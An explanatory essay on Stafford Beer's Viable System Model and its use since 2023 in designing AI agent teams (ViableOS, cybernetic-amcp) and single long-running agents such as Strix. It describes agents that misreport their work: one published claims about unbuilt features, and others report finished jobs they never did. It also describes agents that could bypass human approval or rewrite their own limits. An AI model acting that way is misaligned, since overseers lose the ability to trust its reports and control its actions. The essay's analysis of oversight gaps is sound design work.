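# The Viable System Model in Multi-Agent AI and AI Governance: Proposals since 2023

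## What is the Viable System Model, and why did AI developers take it up?

The Viable System Model (VSM) is a theory of organisation by Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It holds that any organisation that can survive in a changing environment performs five functions, which Beer numbered System 1 to System 5, and that particular channels must connect them. Beer developed the model over about thirty years, starting in the steel industry in the early 1950s. His best-known account is *Brain of the Firm* (1972), and the model's largest application was in Chile between 1971 and 1973, under Salvador Allende's government. Since about 2023, programmers and management writers have used the model to design teams of AI agents, to structure single agents that run for long periods, and to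 work out how companies and governments should control AI.

### The five systems in a small bakery

In his retrospective paper *The Viable System Model* (1989), Beer lists a bakery among the businesses he modelled. Such a bakery might have a dozen staff who bake bread at night, make cakes by day and sell both over a counter.

System 1 consists of the units that do the organization's work, including whoever runs each one day to day. In the bakery, these units are the bread crew, the pastry crew and the shop. Each deals with its own part of the outside world. The bread crew supplies restaurants, the pastry crew takes orders for wedding cakes, and the shop serves whoever walks in. In the model, these units run themselves as far as possible. Angela Espinosa, a cybernetician who worked closely with Beer, says that only the need to hold the whole organization together should limit their autonomy.

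Units that run themselves get in each other's way. In a bakery, if the pastry crew finds the oven full at six in the morning, it may come in at five the next day. The bread crew then loses an hour and starts earlier too, so the pastry crew moves again, and within a fortnight everyone is working at hours nobody wanted. System 2 is whatever damps this kind of oscillation, which here could be an oven rota and a shared sheet for ordering flour. Any decision behind the rota is the manager's, not System 2's. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) limits System 2 to regulating oscillation and warns that people most often misread the model on this point and on System 3*.

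System 3 manages present operations as a whole. The bakery's manager divides staff hours and money among the three units, agrees with each what it will deliver in return, and steps in when a unit fails to deliver. Huygh and De Haes (2019), in *Investigating IT Governance through the Viable System Model*, treat these as separate channels for resource bargaining, accountability and intervention. Most of what the manager knows comes from the crews' own reports. System 3* (read "three star") bypasses these reports by examining the work directly. Occasionally, and without notice, the manager weighs a tray of loaves, opens the cold store and counts the till. Beer, whose standard example is an audit, describes such checks as sporadic and "high-variety", meaning that they capture details of the work that a report's summary figure leaves out.

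System 4 is the part of the organisation that monitors the outside world and plans for the future. At the bakery, this means noticing that a supermarket two streets away is installing its own bread ovens and working out how the bakery could respond. This requires understanding both the bakery and its surroundings, so Huygh and De Haes place a model of the organisation itself inside System 4.

System 5 decides what kind of business the bakery is, which might be a neighbourhood bread shop that also makes cakes or a wedding-cake business that also sells loaves. This decision matters most when Systems 3 and 4 conflict. The manager wants to spend this year's surplus on wages and repairs, while the person watching the supermarket wants a second oven. Sales figures alone can't determine how much to give up now for the future, so the owners have to decide based on the bakery's purpose. Beer thought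 this arrangement was fragile because the people at the top have usually been promoted for running operations well, and they return to that work if nobody is doing the work of System 4. An owner who used to be a baker will go back to baking the first time a batch fails. Beer writes that an organisation in that state still reacts to prods but cannot plan, and he compares it to a cat without a forebrain.

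One more channel, called algedonic from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, runs straight to the top. Suppose a customer collapses after eating a cake labelled "nut-free". The shop assistant rings the owner instead of putting this in the weekly report, and the shop stops selling cakes before anyone has found out which tray was wrong. In the glossary to the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981), Beer defines algedonic regulation as regulation without analysis. It can override ordinary, reasoned control, just as a fail-safe device shuts down a whole plant when a critical reading goes too high, whatever the cause. The channel can also carry good news.

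### Functions, and systems inside systems

Systems 2 to 5 together make up the metasystem, though some writers, including Huygh and De Haes, leave out System 2. Beer's glossary warns against taking the word "metasystem" to imply rank. A metasystem is of a higher logical order than the thing it regulates, just as a school's timetable is of a higher order than a single class's. The oven rota doesn't rank above the crews, but it settles a question that neither crew could settle from its own schedule.

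Beer warns that none of the boxes in his diagrams is a place on an organisation chart for a person or department. He notes that senior managers all have dealings in Systems 3, 4 and 5. In a bakery of twelve, the same owner might draw up the rota, check the cold store and worry about the supermarket. So naming five people, or five programs, after the five systems is very little evidence that anyone is performing the functions. Beer accepts that the model has no single correct interpretation, only more and less useful ones, but he thinks some are plainly wrong because they destroy its power to explain survival.

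The model's most unusual claim is recursion, which Beer stated as "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". The bread crew, for example, has the five functions on a smaller scale. Its bakers shape and bake the loaves, and they have a usual order for using the mixer. A head baker assigns shifts and occasionally cuts open a loaf to check it. Someone tries out new flours, and the crew has an idea of what good bread is. The bakery may in turn be one operating unit of a traders' cooperative. Because System 1 consists of viable systems, the oven is not one of its units, even though the bakery depends on it.

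Recursion also gives an analyst a place to stop. When Beer charts one level, he treats the units below it as black boxes and leaves their insides for the next chart. A corporation with six divisions of six companies each would need thirty-six charts at the third level, although he accepts studying just one typical or troublesome division. There is also no single correct chain of levels. The head baker belongs to the bread crew and also to a family, and Beer held that every viable system belongs to an endless number of such chains.

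### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer took his account of why organisations need this structure from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. Ashby measured complexity by *variety*, the number of distinguishable states or behaviours a system can show. A light switch has a variety of two, while a bakery on a Saturday morning has too many possible states to count in practice.

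Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derives a limit on control from a game based on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. A disturbance sets the row, and the regulator sees it and picks a column, trying to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always made the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

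Suppose a regulator has 6 responses to 30 possible disturbances, and each response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator can then produce the same outcome for at most 6 disturbances, so at least 5 different outcomes remain (30 ÷ 6), whatever it chooses. To produce a single outcome for all 30 disturbances, it would need at least 30 responses.

The general form of this law of requisite variety uses Shannon's entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits and allows for some states being more common than others. For outcomes E, disturbances D and responses R:

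H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

If all the states in the example are equally likely, H(D) is about 4.9 bits and H(R) is about 2.6 bits. This leaves at least 2.3 bits of uncertainty in the outcome, equivalent to 5 equally likely results. The condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance to someone who knows the response.

H(D) ≤ H(D,R) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

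Subtracting H(R) from both ends gives the law.

The condition matters because different disturbances can lead to the same outcome without any response. A thick brick oven holds its heat whether the night is warm or freezing, so the loaf comes out the same. Ashby covers such cases with an extra term. If each outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k, and with k = 5 the bakery's 30 disturbances and 6 responses could in principle yield one steady result. An online reference entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a fairly complex environment. So a small repertoire of responses does not prove that control will fail, because the result also depends on how much disturbance the surroundings absorb.

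The law also sets only a minimum for the variety of outcomes. In a particular table, the regulator may be unable to reach that minimum, and the remaining outcomes may all be bad. Ashby wrote that the theorem "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns possible arrangements in a table. It can rule out a design but cannot show that one will work.

Beer concluded from the law that when the two sides of a relationship differ in variety, managers must reduce the larger or increase the smaller. The bakery reduces the variety of orders it receives by offering nine kinds of cake and asking for two days' notice. It increases the variety of its own responses by letting shop assistants replace a bad loaf without asking. The same reasoning supports the autonomy of System 1, because a manager with a handful of instructions cannot match everything that happens in three workplaces, so the crews have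 to deal with most of it themselves. More information does not help if the responses stay few. Beer's example was the psychiatry of his day, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses and hardly more than a handful of treatments.

Critics called the law a tautology. Beer replied that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong", which is a fair defence of the theorem but a weaker defence of applying it to a real firm, where no one can list all the disturbances or check that the condition holds.

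### What "viable" promises

Beer used the dictionary definition of viable, "capable of independent existence". This independence is always relative to some surroundings. An astronaut needs a space suit, but Beer did not think this made the astronaut less viable. A bakery likewise can be viable even though it needs flour and customers.

An organisation can be viable without doing its job well. Beer considered the objection that any existing organisation is viable by definition, and answered that it might not last. He also argued that existence does not prove an organisation is effective, citing universities, or efficient, citing hospitals. Viability does not make an organisation ethical either. Espinosa writes that the model works for organisations "with a range of values", and a bakery that sells underweight loaves and underpays its night shift could still perform all five functions well.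 Beer also said that the purpose of a system is what it does. Pérez Ríos (2025) points out in *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* that different observers of the same organisation will still disagree about what that purpose is.

One part of a system can also maintain a separate identity at the expense of the system it is meant to serve. Beer called this pathological autopoiesis, and the writer Dan Davies (2026) discusses it in *the go of the thing*. If the pastry crew keeps taking prestigious wedding orders that lose money and tie up the oven, the crew may flourish for years while the bakery goes out of business.

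Beer called the five functions necessary and sufficient for viability. He conceded that the number was arbitrary and that dividing the functions differently might have produced four or seven. But he thought some function must close the system off and give it an identity, as System 5 does. He accepted that nobody can prove such a model and pointed instead to the many organisations, from steelworks to honeybee colonies, onto which he and others had mapped it. These mappings support the model less than they seem to, because a successful mapping shows only that people can describe an organisation in Beer's vocabulary. Showing that the functions are necessary would require cases in which organisations lacked one and failed for that reason. Beer did report such failures from his consulting, but by his own account nobody had kept a systematic archive of applications. Later researchers have tried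 to test the claim with surveys of firms.

### From self-managing software to language-model agents

Beer saw no difficulty in applying the theory to machines, and mentioned computer-based communication networks as a possible subject. Others took up the idea well before the current wave of AI. Thompson (2011), in *Viable Computing Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Liverpool John Moores University, combined the VSM with autonomic computing, an IBM programme for software that would manage itself, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the body. Thompson was responding to software that was becoming too large and complex for the people who maintained it. The thesis restated Beer's model in set theory, describing how the five systems relate to one another and how each level of recursion relates to the next, and worked through two case studies. The resulting framework was a prototype that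 programmers might later turn into code.

Management researchers used the model for a different purpose, overseeing a company's information technology. Huygh and De Haes trace this work to a 2005 study by Joe Peppard, and list other uses of the VSM since 2001 in software architecture, information security, supply chains and project management. A 2014 review that they cite found only thirteen relevant articles in information systems, and the earlier work on IT governance had stayed conceptual. Their own case study of one company shows that the model can describe how a firm governs its IT, but does not compare that firm with others organised differently.

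Interest revived with LLM agents, programs in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory, schedule and limits. A multi-agent framework is a library for setting up several agents and the rules for passing messages and work between them. Once agents could act, their developers met problems that the bakery's manager would recognise, such as two agents overwriting the same file, one spending the budget, or another reporting that it had finished a job it never did.

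At about the same time, Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), about why large organisations make terrible decisions, brought Beer's ideas to general readers. The programmer who wrote vsm, a Ruby library for building agents, found the model through that book. An earlier agent by the same team had checked a goal, acted and checked again, with no policy above the loop and no way to coordinate several agents. Other developers went back to the older texts. The website of Strix, a single long-running agent, includes *Ashby Ch 11*, a rewritten version of Ashby's chapter on requisite variety. This evidence comes from practitioners' own sites, so it shows how particular people found the model but not how many developers use it.

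The proposals differ mainly in what they treat as the viable system. In some, such as ViableOS, it is a team of agents, and the five functions are divided among the agents and the software that connects them. In Strix and vsm, it is a single agent, and the functions are parts of its harness. Theorists have tried to restate Beer's model in mathematics that would apply to artificial agents. Writers on governance apply the model to the people and institutions around the technology. Pérez Ríos, for example, follows the effects of AI from the individual through communities and countries to the planet, and looks at each level for functions that are missing or failing.

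## How is the model turned into a team of AI agents?

ViableOS, which Philipp Enderle announced in February 2026, is the most detailed public design for a team of agents that follows Beer's model. Enderle spent nine years as a strategy consultant, mostly redesigning German car companies, and is now the sole founder of a small healthcare software firm in Germany. Almost everything public about ViableOS comes from his own articles and the project's documentation.

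*Your AI Agents Need an Org Chart* (Enderle, 2026) traces the project to a failed attempt to run three agents together at the firm. A coding agent wrote software, an operations agent watched the server, and a "go-to-market" agent drafted web pages and researched competitors. Each did well alone. Within a week of Enderle running them together, the go-to-market agent had published a comparison table on the firm's website that included two features nobody had built. Meanwhile, the coding agent was rewriting the login software, but the operations agent had not been informed. The operations agent treated the new version as a breaking change and sent Enderle an alert at two in the morning.

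Enderle scored the team against Beer's six functions, counting the audit separately, and found only one, operations. The agents had no rules for dealing with one another, nobody looked at the team as a whole, and Enderle had accepted their reports without checking them. Four popular agent frameworks scored about as low.

### The configuration

Enderle then wrote a configuration for the whole team in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. The configuration has a block for each function.

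The identity block corresponds to System 5. It gives the firm's purpose, to let therapists attend to patients instead of paperwork, and three values: patient privacy above everything, reliability before speed, and simplicity before extra features. Enderle writes these down because a coding agent sometimes has to choose between shipping quickly and writing tests, and the right choice depends on what kind of firm it works for. The block also reserves three kinds of decision for a human: price changes, anything that touches patient data, and publishing to production (making a change live for customers).

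Each System 1 unit has a purpose, a set of tools and a limit on what it may do alone. System 3 gives each unit a share of resources and adds a weekly report.

| Unit | May do alone | Needs approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Development | Fix bugs | Features | 60% |
| Operations | Monitor and send alerts | Deployments | 20% |
| Go-to-Market | Draft content | Publishing | 20% |

The budget shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the agents that coordinate, audit or scan. The later software lets users set a budget for those agents too. The limits are short English sentences that can be read in more than one way. For example, a bug fix that changes what customers see might or might not count as a feature.

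System 2 consists of three triggers. When Go-to-Market mentions a feature on the website, someone must confirm with Product Development that the feature exists. When Product Development deploys a new feature, Go-to-Market and Operations get a notice. When Operations sees a performance problem after a deployment, it sends the logs to Product Development with a priority tag.

The second trigger does not quite cover the night-time alert, because it applies to new features and the coding agent was rewriting login code. An agent that followed the trigger exactly would still have told nobody. A reader who posts as signalstack and runs a similar team commented under Enderle's article that triggers are easy to write but hard to list in full. If there are too many, agents wait for approval of trivial steps, and if there are too few, they collide. This is an example of Ashby's law, since a short list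 of triggers has to match everything that three agents might do to one another.

Enderle replied that it is often better to divide the work differently. Units that overlap less need fewer rules, an idea Enderle credits to Martin Pfiffner, a management cybernetician. Signalstack agreed that much of the trouble came from two agents sharing a data store.

The audit block, System 3*, lists three checks to run "bi-weekly", presumably every two weeks. For code, the auditor reads the last five saved changes and checks whether the tests really passed. For marketing, it compares the website's claims with the features the firm has shipped. For privacy, it searches the agents' prompts and logs for patient data.

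ViableOS later added a rule that the auditor must use a model from a different company than the System 1 agents do, so that both are less likely to make the same mistake. But if patient data has leaked into the logs, an auditor reading them for the privacy check sends that data to a second company, unless the auditor's model runs on the firm's own machines, which ViableOS also supports.

In the February configuration, any failed check goes straight to a human. Signalstack had found that this works but keeps interrupting the agents. Enderle responded with a graded scheme, which was still an experiment. The auditor would report to System 3, which would judge how serious the problem was. If a file failed to save, System 3 would tell the agent to try again. If an agent produced a wrong result but nothing irreversible had happened, the system would undo the result and mention it in a weekly digest.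 Anything involving customer data, spending or the live product would stop until a human had looked at it.

System 4 watches three named competitors, new language models, breaking changes in the firm's programming tools, and changes to privacy and healthcare law. The February configuration has no schedule for this scanning and no recipient for the findings. Enderle added a recipient in March.

### Messages, deadlines and alarms

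In a follow-up article about the connections between agents, *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?* (2026), Enderle argues, as Beer did, that viability requires specific channels as well as capable parts. If five agents can all message one another, they have 20 one-way channels (5 × 4), and a message about a resource conflict looks the same as one about an emergency.

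ViableOS generates one agent for each operational unit and one each for Systems 2, 3, 3*, 4 and 5. Enderle's three agents would therefore become eight, and the possible one-way channels between them would rise from six to 56. The redesign relies on rules about which agents may message which others to reduce that number.

Under these rules, System 3 can give the units orders, such as to move 20% of the token budget (the allowance for paid model use) to an urgent task. The auditor can read the units' work but not change it. System 4 briefs System 3, for example on a competitor's new product. System 5 checks that neither present operations nor outside scanning crowds out the other. Any agent can raise an alarm with System 5 and the human.

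ViableOS's documentation also sums up the permissions by stating that System 1 talks only to System 2. Taken literally, this would stop a unit from raising an alarm or answering an order from System 3, so the full permission table presumably has exceptions.

An order can also arrive and then disappear. A language model works from its context window, the limited stretch of recent text that it can take in at once. Suppose System 3 instructs an agent to use a cheaper model for routine tasks. Enderle estimates that the order lasts for 20 to 40 turns before newer messages push it out, and the agent then carries on as if it had never come. ViableOS's remedy is a protocol with the German name *Vollzug*, meaning the carrying out of an order. It has three steps:

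1. The agent acknowledges the order within 30 minutes.
2. It carries out the order within 48 hours. The limit varies with the size of the organisation, from 12 hours for two people to a week for ten.
3. It reports what changed, with evidence.

A missed deadline triggers an escalation. Enderle writes that every step has a hard timeout, but the published settings include timeouts only for acknowledgement and execution. Unless the 48-hour limit also covers reporting, an agent can fail to report without missing a deadline.

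Enderle says Beer borrowed the word *Vollzug* because English has no equivalent, but gives no reference. The attribution is doubtful, since *Vollzug* is an ordinary word in German administration, as is *Quittung* (receipt), Enderle's name for the first step.

Much of Enderle's other vocabulary matches Pfiffner's. In the book club slides *Buchclub SCiO vom 28.1.2021*, Pfiffner (2021) labels System 3 "Optimieren" and System 3* "Auditieren", where Enderle writes "optimization" and "audit". Pfiffner also lists dominance as a typical disorder of organisations, and Enderle planned an article on "the dominance problem". The slides do not contain the word *Vollzug*.

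A more likely origin of the protocol is Pfiffner's work on communication channels. In *Diagnosing and Designing Communication Channels (Step VI)*, Pfiffner (2022) asks whether messages travel by the right channel, make sense to the receiver and arrive in time, and puts responsibility on the sender. A compulsory acknowledgement would fit that view well, but this link is a guess. The closest equivalent in Beer's own work is the accountability that units owe System 3 in return for resources.

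When a deadline passes or a problem arises, the matter follows one of four routes. The last column below assumes that each agent on the route takes all the time it is allowed.

| Type of problem | Route | Limit per step | Longest wait before it reaches a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | System 2, System 3, human | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Quality | System 3, human | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Strategic | System 4, System 5, human | 4 hours | 8 hours |
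| Algedonic | System 5, human | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The algedonic route in ViableOS differs slightly from Beer's. In the bakery, the shop assistant rings the owner, but in ViableOS the alert goes first to the System 5 agent, another language model, and then to the human.

ViableOS sets these figures from a description of the organisation, not from Beer's theory, and users can override them. Teams of one or two people get shorter deadlines, daily reports and more human approval, while teams of ten or more get weekly reports and give their agents more freedom. A regulated business also gets a monthly check of the assumptions behind its plans. The whole team of agents can switch between normal, elevated and crisis modes, which change how much the agents may do alone and how soon a problem is escalated.

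### What the software produces

ViableOS can interview the user in a chat window and turn the answers into a configuration, so the user does not have to write it by hand. The interviewer is a language model with a 650-line prompt about the VSM and instructions never to use academic terms, according to ViableOS's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of developer notes in German. A checker then warns if any of the six functions is missing from the configuration. It can detect that the audit block is missing, but not whether any agent carries out the audits.

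The main product is a folder of files for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Each agent gets six text files. SOUL.md holds the agent's identity, values and rules of behaviour. SKILL.md covers protocols and ways to avoid endless loops, and HEARTBEAT.md lists scheduled tasks. The rest describe the other agents, the human operator and the structure of the agent's memory. All the agents share a file of coordination rules. A settings file, openclaw.json, records each agent's model, the backup if that model fails, and who may message whom.

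Ordinary software applies the settings file, so an agent runs on its assigned model whatever text it produces, and the software can block a forbidden message. The text files only become part of the agent's prompt. According to the *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide*, a third-party manual, an agent reads SOUL.md at the start of every session. OpenClaw's standard template for this file includes the words "This file is yours to evolve", with only a request that the agent inform the user of any change. An agent can therefore rewrite its own limits unless ViableOS's version omits those words or the operator locks the file.

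Enderle also dropped an early principle. The February article describes System 2 as a set of rules, like traffic lights, not as a coordinator agent. But the generated folder contains a coordinator agent, so a language model now has to apply the rules.

In March 2026, Enderle wrote that ViableOS produced the configuration for an organisation but did not yet run it. No program monitored or enforced the Vollzug deadlines, or sent problems along their routes. HEARTBEAT.md can prompt an agent to look for overdue orders the next time it runs, but the agent still has to find them and act on them. The software's 245 automated tests cover the generator and the checker, but not a working team of agents.

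Version 0.3 of ViableOS was supposed to add a runtime engine, but there is no public sign that one has appeared. The repository had received no new code by early April 2026. In May, the developer notes listed no module for running agents. In late June, the latest article in Enderle's feed was still the one in which Enderle promised to write about the engine next.

ViableOS can also export a configuration as a Python package for LangGraph, a library for building agent systems as graphs of steps. Such a graph can make a check compulsory, because the system can only move between steps along connections the programmer has drawn. The project's documentation describes the package as compatible with LangGraph but does not mention any compulsory checks.

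### The false advertisement, step by step

Suppose the go-to-market agent has its new files and starts on the same comparison table. It may draft the table alone, but the first System 2 trigger should then make it confirm each feature with Product Development. This rule is a sentence in the shared coordination file. It works if the agent has the sentence in its context, recognises that a table row is a claim about a feature, and asks Product Development to confirm it.

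If the permissions work as ViableOS summarises them, the question goes to the coordinator agent, which passes it to Product Development. A language model again generates the answer. The coding agent will probably find that two features are missing if it looks through the code, but it may confirm that they exist if it relies on an old planning document.

The next barrier comes at publication, which requires a human's approval under both the unit's own limit and the list of reserved decisions. This is the best safeguard in the design, since a sole founder would probably notice that two features do not exist. But the configuration also gives the go-to-market agent a tool for editing the website. If that tool can change the live site, the agent can publish without approval, and the rule against doing so is only an instruction in its prompt. Withholding the live site's password from the agent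 would prevent this. ViableOS lists restrictions on tools among its security features, but Enderle's configuration does not distinguish between editing a draft and publishing it.

If the agent does publish, there is no reason to expect an alarm, because the algedonic channel relies on some agent recognising an emergency, and the agent that made the mistake has recorded a finished job. The next chance to catch the mistake is the audit, which may be two weeks away. The auditor is instructed to compare the website with what the firm has shipped, so it could well find the error. Under the February configuration, Enderle would then hear at once, while the quality route from March goes to System 3 first and may take two hours longer.

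System 3 would then order the go-to-market agent to remove the table. If the agent never acknowledges the order, the problem should enter the operational route after 30 minutes and reach Enderle within another four hours. If it acknowledges the order but does nothing, the deadline for a firm this small is 12 hours, and Enderle should hear of the problem after about 16 hours, or 52 under the standard 48-hour limit. If the agent wrongly reports success, it meets every deadline, and the mistake stays on the website until somebody examines the evidence or the next audit takes place.

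All these times depend on a program to track them. Without the runtime engine, ordinary software enforces only the rules in the settings file. These mainly set the choice of models and the limits on messages, which would not have kept the false table off the website.

A stronger arrangement has ordinary software check an agent's proposals before they are carried out. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a reference model for company IT that draws on Ashby. In it, a language model proposes each action, and a policy engine decides whether it is carried out. A policy engine is a program that applies written rules in the same way every time. A human policy auditor checks and co-signs the rules but may not write any in the area under review.

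For the comparison table, such an engine could block publication until every feature in the text appears on a list of shipped features. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and a language model would probably still have to pick the claims out of ordinary prose. But the go-to-market agent could no longer skip the check by accident.

### Other designs for teams

Few other proposals for teams are this detailed. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that a highly capable part is not enough to make the whole system viable, and that broad machine intelligence might come from viable systems nested inside one another instead of one enormous model. It applies Beer's recursion to AI but does not specify messages, permissions or deadlines. Belshaw, in *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, draws a VSM diagram for a two-person business that wants AI agents to supply some of its requisite variety. The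 diagram has four areas of work, a coordination column and an alarm line that goes straight to the identity function. It treats the business as the viable system and the agents as some of the resources the business uses.

The closest parallel in code is cybernetic-amcp, a framework in Elixir, a programming language suited to running many processes at once. *VSM Code Archeology Research* (jmanhype, 2026), a review published by the account that owns the repository, examines more than 30 source files and separates working code from placeholders. It estimates that 55 to 60% of the implementation is real, and concludes that an AI almost certainly generated the overall structure before someone filled in the parts that had to work.

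Some of those parts enforce limits in a way that ViableOS does not. System 2 hands out a fixed number of work slots and raises the priority of tasks that have waited a long time, so that no agent waits forever. System 3 includes a rate limiter, which allows, for example, 100 language-model requests from System 4 every five minutes and refuses any request that has no budget. This limit is in the code, so an agent cannot get around it by persuasion. The alarm channel also has exact thresholds, counting five errors within ten seconds as pain and 15 successes within 30 seconds as pleasure.

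These thresholds count events and ignore their meaning. A false advertisement that publishes without an error would register as a success.

The weak parts are mostly in the higher functions. System 5 stores policies and keeps their last ten versions, but its four functions for finding violations, overlaps, conflicts and gaps always return an empty list. The code for recursion can start smaller systems inside the main one, each with its own quota of memory and workers, and shuts one down after three violations. But the usage figures it checks are random numbers, so it would shut systems down by chance. The five functions inside each smaller system are empty placeholders. Some of the code that appears to send messages between systems only logs them as sent, without sending them.

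cybernetic-amcp and ViableOS therefore have nearly opposite gaps. ViableOS can express a rule such as "check that the feature exists" but has no engine to enforce it, while cybernetic-amcp has working limits on requests and resources but no working check on whether a policy has been broken.

jmanhype also reviewed Jido, another Elixir framework, and judged it ready for production use. Its structure matches Systems 1 to 3 in part, with little for Systems 4 and 5. In Jido, the function that decides what an agent should do has no effect on the outside world. It returns the agent's new state and a list of instructions, and a separate server process carries them out. A developer who wanted a compulsory check on publishing could put it between those two stages.

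## How is the model used to build a single long-running agent?

When one agent performs the functions of all five systems, parts of its harness and prompt carry them out, so no messages have to pass between separate agents. Tim Kellogg, a software developer, built the best documented of these agents, Strix, in December 2025 without knowing Beer's model, and matched its parts to the five systems a few weeks later. Three other projects started from the model, according to their developers: Norman Hilbert's Viable System Generator, Scott Werner's Ruby library vsm, and the Python package CogOS. Nearly all the evidence about how well these agents work comes from their developers.

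### Strix before the model

*Strix the Stateful Agent* (Kellogg, 2025) describes Strix, a personal assistant that took a couple of weekends to write. It tracks tasks and reminders to help with Kellogg's ADHD, and Kellogg communicates with it through Discord, a chat service. Strix runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it can also edit files, run commands and search the web.

Strix runs when a message arrives, a two-hour timer goes off, or a job it scheduled earlier falls due. In a timed run, it picks one task, such as researching a topic or looking for faults in its logs, and usually finishes without sending anything. Replies to messages are also optional, because Strix sends them by calling a tool. In Kellogg's first version, the program posted the model's final text automatically, so every message got exactly one answer.

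The language model retains nothing between runs, so the harness rebuilds the prompt each time. It uses memory blocks, which are short texts about things such as Strix's persona, values and current focus, and the last 40 entries from a journal that Strix writes. Longer notes are in files that Strix has to open.

Strix can change its notes at any time, but it must save them with Git, a program that keeps every saved version of files, so that Kellogg can see what changed. Its own code is better protected: Strix edits a separate copy, runs the tests and sends Kellogg a proposal, and Kellogg installs the new version by hand. Its instructions forbid changing the main copy directly. A firmer barrier is that Strix lacks the administrator rights needed to restart the program.

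Kellogg first looked to physics to explain the result. *Is Strix Alive?* (Kellogg, 2026), posted on 1 January, calls the agent a "complex dissipative system", meaning one that keeps its order only while energy flows through it. Kellogg learned about the VSM the following weekend.

### The five systems in Strix and Lumen

In *Viable Systems*, published on 9 January 2026, Kellogg applies the model to Strix and to Lumen, a coding agent Kellogg runs at work.

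System 1 consists of the model's inference and its tool calls, such as sending a message or editing a file. Kellogg concludes that a model that cannot call tools reliably cannot support a viable agent. For the same reason, models trained for coding also suit quite different jobs, including marketing.

System 2 prevents runs from interfering with one another. If a message arrives during a timed run, two runs could edit the same memory at once. Strix therefore has a lock that only one run can hold at a time, and the new message waits until the lock is free. Lumen has a queue instead. If it comes across a second project while working on the first, it calls a tool that adds a description of the new work to the queue, and then finishes the first project.

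Kellogg has also tried running Lumen on two or more computers, each with its own copy of the memory, and using Git to merge the copies. Git can detect when both copies have changed the same line, but not when two different lines contradict each other, for example if one copy records that a customer wants a feature and the other records that the customer has left.

Strix's working notes, which Kellogg's account tkellogg posted as *VSM*, define System 2 more narrowly than as a general memory system. They exclude the journal, the event log and the search function, because storing and finding information does not settle conflicts.

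System 3 allocates scarce resources, which for Strix meant money. Kellogg first ran the agent on pay-per-use credits, then moved it to a subscription account with hard caps on use over five-hour and weekly periods. In December, these caps repeatedly took Strix offline for parts of a day. They apply to all tasks alike, so an evening of optional research can use up the allowance needed for a reminder the next morning.

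Within the cap, the agents set their own priorities. Each keeps a list of the day's top three, drawn from a folder of project files. Kellogg encourages both agents to manage their own time and relies on their values to keep their choices sensible.

System 4 includes the runs every two hours in which Strix looks at outside sources such as the social network Bluesky. Kellogg notes that any tool that brings in outside data technically counts, but that the real purpose of System 4 is adaptation. For example, an agent that runs a customer database could have a scheduled job that looks for customers who are becoming less friendly. Kellogg recommends working through specific cases like this one to find problems that no existing process would catch. In feedback that Kellogg added to the post, Strix said the account still undersold System 4, because the interesting failures come when an agent meets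 something it has never seen.

System 5 is the set of memory blocks that hold the agent's persona and values. Kellogg writes a first version, explains the job to the agent in conversation and lets it edit the blocks, then gives it real work and plenty of feedback. The agent can therefore rewrite its own stated purpose, which Kellogg accepts as a tradeoff for autonomy. Kellogg thinks people can't control such an agent as they would ordinary software and can only "meta-control" it through its values.

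Kellogg and Strix also doubt that the blocks can produce every kind of character. They compare a language model to a muffin tin, where training fixes the positions of the cups and the blocks only determine which cup the agent drops into. An agent whose written identity doesn't match any cup will keep slipping back to the model's default behaviour. They present this as their current belief, not as a finding.

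For that reason Kellogg trusts logs more than memory blocks, and cites Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. A block may describe the agent as honest, but the log should show whether it was. In December, however, Strix wrote the log entries itself, which limited what they could show, since they were also the agent's own account of its behavior.

### Synthetic dopamine and the dissonance check

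Strix has two mechanisms that Kellogg describes as algedonic. The first, "synthetic dopamine", came out of Strix's main research interest, which is why language models left running for a long time "collapse" into repetitive output. Kellogg wanted the agent to get signs of whether the research was going well without always having to supply them. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Something goes well, such as an experiment, or people respond to one of Strix's posts on Bluesky.
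2. Strix calls a tool that adds a line to a file of "wins". The file is append-only, so new lines go at the end and old ones stay as they are.
3. The harness collects the entries from the last seven days and turns them into a memory block.
4. In later runs, the model reads this block alongside its persona and values.

A win disappears from the prompt after a week. If Strix records no new ones, the block empties, which Kellogg treats as a sign that the work is heading in a bad direction. Unlike training, recording wins doesn't change the model; it just adds a few lines to the prompt. Kellogg says only that the signal "may" reinforce good behaviour. Strix also decides what counts as a win, which is a risk if its judgement is poor.

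The log also differs from Beer's alarm channel because recording a win doesn't interrupt anything, unlike the shop assistant's call to the bakery's owner. The log doesn't bypass a manager either, because the same language model does the work, sets the priorities and reads the values.

The second mechanism looks for "dissonance" between how Strix behaves and how it is supposed to behave:

1. Strix sends a message.
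2. The harness calls a subagent, a separate run of a language model, to check for unwanted behaviour. One example is the stock manner of a chatbot assistant, such as asking idle questions to prolong a conversation.
3. If the subagent finds any, the harness inserts a note into Strix's context.
4. Strix considers whether the behaviour was appropriate and may edit its memory blocks.

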